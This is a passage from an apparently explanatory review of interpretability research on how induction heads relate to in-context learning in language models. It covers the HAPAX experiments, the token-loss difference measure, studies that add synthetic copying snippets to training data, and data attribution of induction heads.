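This mixed result may mean that copying matters more for abstractive tasks than the main HAPAX model suggests, or that the variant lost too much other training signal. A threshold of 0.3 is low enough to remove many tokens that no induction head could have copied, and the team did not train a control with 52.5% of tokens masked at random. The variant therefore shows that some abstractive learning remains with very little copying, but not that this learning is unaffected.

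### Heads that match and then suppress

In the standard model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Their scores rose suddenly early in training and later declined. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 0.8, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

Many of the surviving heads also make copying less likely. Among the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the standard model. Prefix-matching scores don't distinguish these anti-induction heads from induction heads, because both attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

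Şahin and colleagues suggest that some prefix matching survives because a model is partly disposed to it before training. They took the output of an early layer containing a previous-token head in the standard model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded included two of the HAPAX model's three strongest at the end of training. Models have other reasons to learn previous-token heads, such as joining the pieces of a word, so later heads may learn some prefix matching as a by-product.

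This can explain weak matching, but hardly a score above 0.8. The loss may also contribute. At the positions that count towards it, the token that followed the current token earlier is always the wrong prediction, so a head that finds that earlier continuation and suppresses it would lower the loss. Training would then favour matching and discourage copying, as in an anti-induction head.

FV heads and concept induction heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing FV heads hurt abstractive tasks more than removing heads with high prefix-matching scores did. These results count against a strong form of the precursor conjecture, in which FV heads need a large set of working induction heads to develop. FV heads could still need a few induction heads, or build on prefix matching rather than copying.

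The result also leaves open how standard models learn the same tasks. Removing the top two previous-token heads reduced the standard model's accuracy almost to zero, but the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually as such heads were removed. The two models seem to have learned similar abilities in partly different ways. Induction may therefore be unnecessary for these abilities in principle but still part of how ordinary training produces them.

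### The token-loss difference without copying

The token-loss difference behaved differently from few-shot accuracy. In the two extra seeds, it rose to 0.45 nats in the standard model and settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX model, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning the model predicted token 500 worse than token 50. By this measure, the HAPAX model had no in-context learning, although it was learning to form plurals and name capitals from examples.

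The token-loss difference responds strongly to copying because a longer text offers more to copy. Suppose copying can predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500, and lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats. It then lowers the average loss by 0.2 nats at position 50 and 0.7 nats at position 500, which adds 0.5 nats to the difference.

To remove this effect, the team recomputed the measure on texts where copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500. The sudden rise in the standard model disappeared, and the two models improved gradually and were statistically indistinguishable. The phase change in the token-loss difference is therefore mostly a change in how well the model copies.

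This supports one part of the 2022 account, since it ties the rise to what induction heads do, but it also undermines the use of the measure as a general indicator of ICL. The recomputed version probably understates how useful context is, because a pair of tokens that is still new after 500 tokens is likely to be rarer, and harder to predict, than one that is new after 50. This bias applies to both models, so it should not affect the comparison between them.

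### Adding copying to the training data

Stronger copying might not help abstractive learning much if weaker copying barely harms it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz tested extra copying by mixing artificial snippets into the Pile. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 in the same order (forward), in reverse (backward), or in an order chosen by coin toss (mixed). At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

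All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets took the place of some natural text. The study covered models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, trained with three seeds each. At 1 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training data | 14 standard benchmarks (%) | 19 function tasks (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 24.2 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
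| With forward snippets | 23.9 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| With backward snippets | 23.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| With mixed snippets | 24.3 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

Scores on the benchmarks, which cover subjects such as science and mathematics and used three examples per prompt, hardly changed. On the function tasks, which used ten examples, the models with snippets did clearly worse. The drop was largest on simple tasks. For example, accuracy at putting a word into capitals fell from 54.8% to between 33% and 39%, depending on the kind of snippet.

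Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism does not make a model depend on it. Their results for the smaller models support this better than those for the largest. At 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, training with snippets produced induction heads in earlier layers but no consistent gain in few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and higher induction peaks, and more of its top heads showed some induction. The models trained with snippets at that size, which did worse on the function tasks, also had weaker induction, at least by the attention scores.

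Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced the 1-billion-parameter natural-text model's accuracy on the function tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. The reductions in the models with snippets were smaller, between 8.7% and 14.5%, so the natural-text model relied more on its strongest induction heads. But its accuracy fell only from 20.0% to about 16.1%, which is still higher than that of any model with snippets before any heads were removed. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something else, and the natural text that the snippets displaced is an obvious candidate, as the researchers acknowledge.

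The study does not conflict with HAPAX. Ten of its 19 function tasks, such as choosing the first of three words, are extractive, so it is unsurprising that models rely on induction heads for them. HAPAX models also fail at such tasks. Ablation in a trained model measures what that model relies on, whereas HAPAX tests what a model can learn when copying is weak.

The two papers also use "anti-induction" differently. Sabry and Belz use it to mean copying backwards, where a model that has seen "A B" predicts "A" when it next sees "B". They found almost no such heads, even in models trained on reversed snippets, where scores stayed below about 0.04. However, their score measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, so it would miss a head that attends directly to the token before that copy.

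### Tracing induction heads to training texts

A third approach leaves the text natural but changes how often the model learns from particular passages. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training text contributes to a chosen induction head. For a text $z$, the estimate is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the text, and $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. The gradients measure how each responds to small changes in the head's weights, and $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss. A positive value means training on the text pushes the weights towards stronger induction.

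The team retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and examined all the training text from the period when the head formed, which was just over a million sequences for the smallest model. The most influential sequences were highly repetitive, and many would look like poor training data. They included XML and LaTeX markup, database rows and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

Chen and colleagues then either ignored the gradients from the most influential texts, up to about 10% of the total, or added copies of those texts. Ignoring the gradients delayed or weakened the induction head, while adding copies made it form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen texts had almost no effect. No particular passage was essential, however. Influential texts were spread evenly through training, and those from one period worked about as well as those from another. The head also continued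 to strengthen when the team temporarily ignored a random 95% of the text. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that repetition in general determines whether the heads form.

ICL changed along with the heads, declining when the team ignored the influential texts and improving when they repeated them. They describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads drive ICL. But they measured ICL only by a version of the token-loss difference, comparing the loss at token 500 with the average loss over the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles. They did not test few-shot accuracy.

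HAPAX produced the same pattern on almost the same measure. In both studies, less training on repetition led to weaker induction heads and a smaller benefit from longer text. The researchers disagree only about ICL in general. HAPAX shows that this measure can collapse while abstractive few-shot learning continues.

The causal claim also needs qualifying, because the team changed the training texts, which may have affected both the heads and the loss. Repetitive passages could also teach a model other ways of using context, and Chen and colleagues concede that such hidden factors may contribute. HAPAX has the same problem because it alters a third of the training signal, not just one type of head.

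In Chen and colleagues' experiments, induction heads eventually reached similar scores regardless of which texts the team ignored or repeated. The intervention therefore mainly changes when induction heads form, so it would be useful for testing the precursor conjecture. If FV heads need induction heads in order to develop, delaying the induction heads should delay the FV heads and abstractive few-shot accuracy by a similar amount. HAPAX found no such delay in accuracy, but its models had learned to avoid repetition as well as to copy less. Ignoring a small share of the text would disturb training much less, though the test would need models large enough to learn few-shot tasks.
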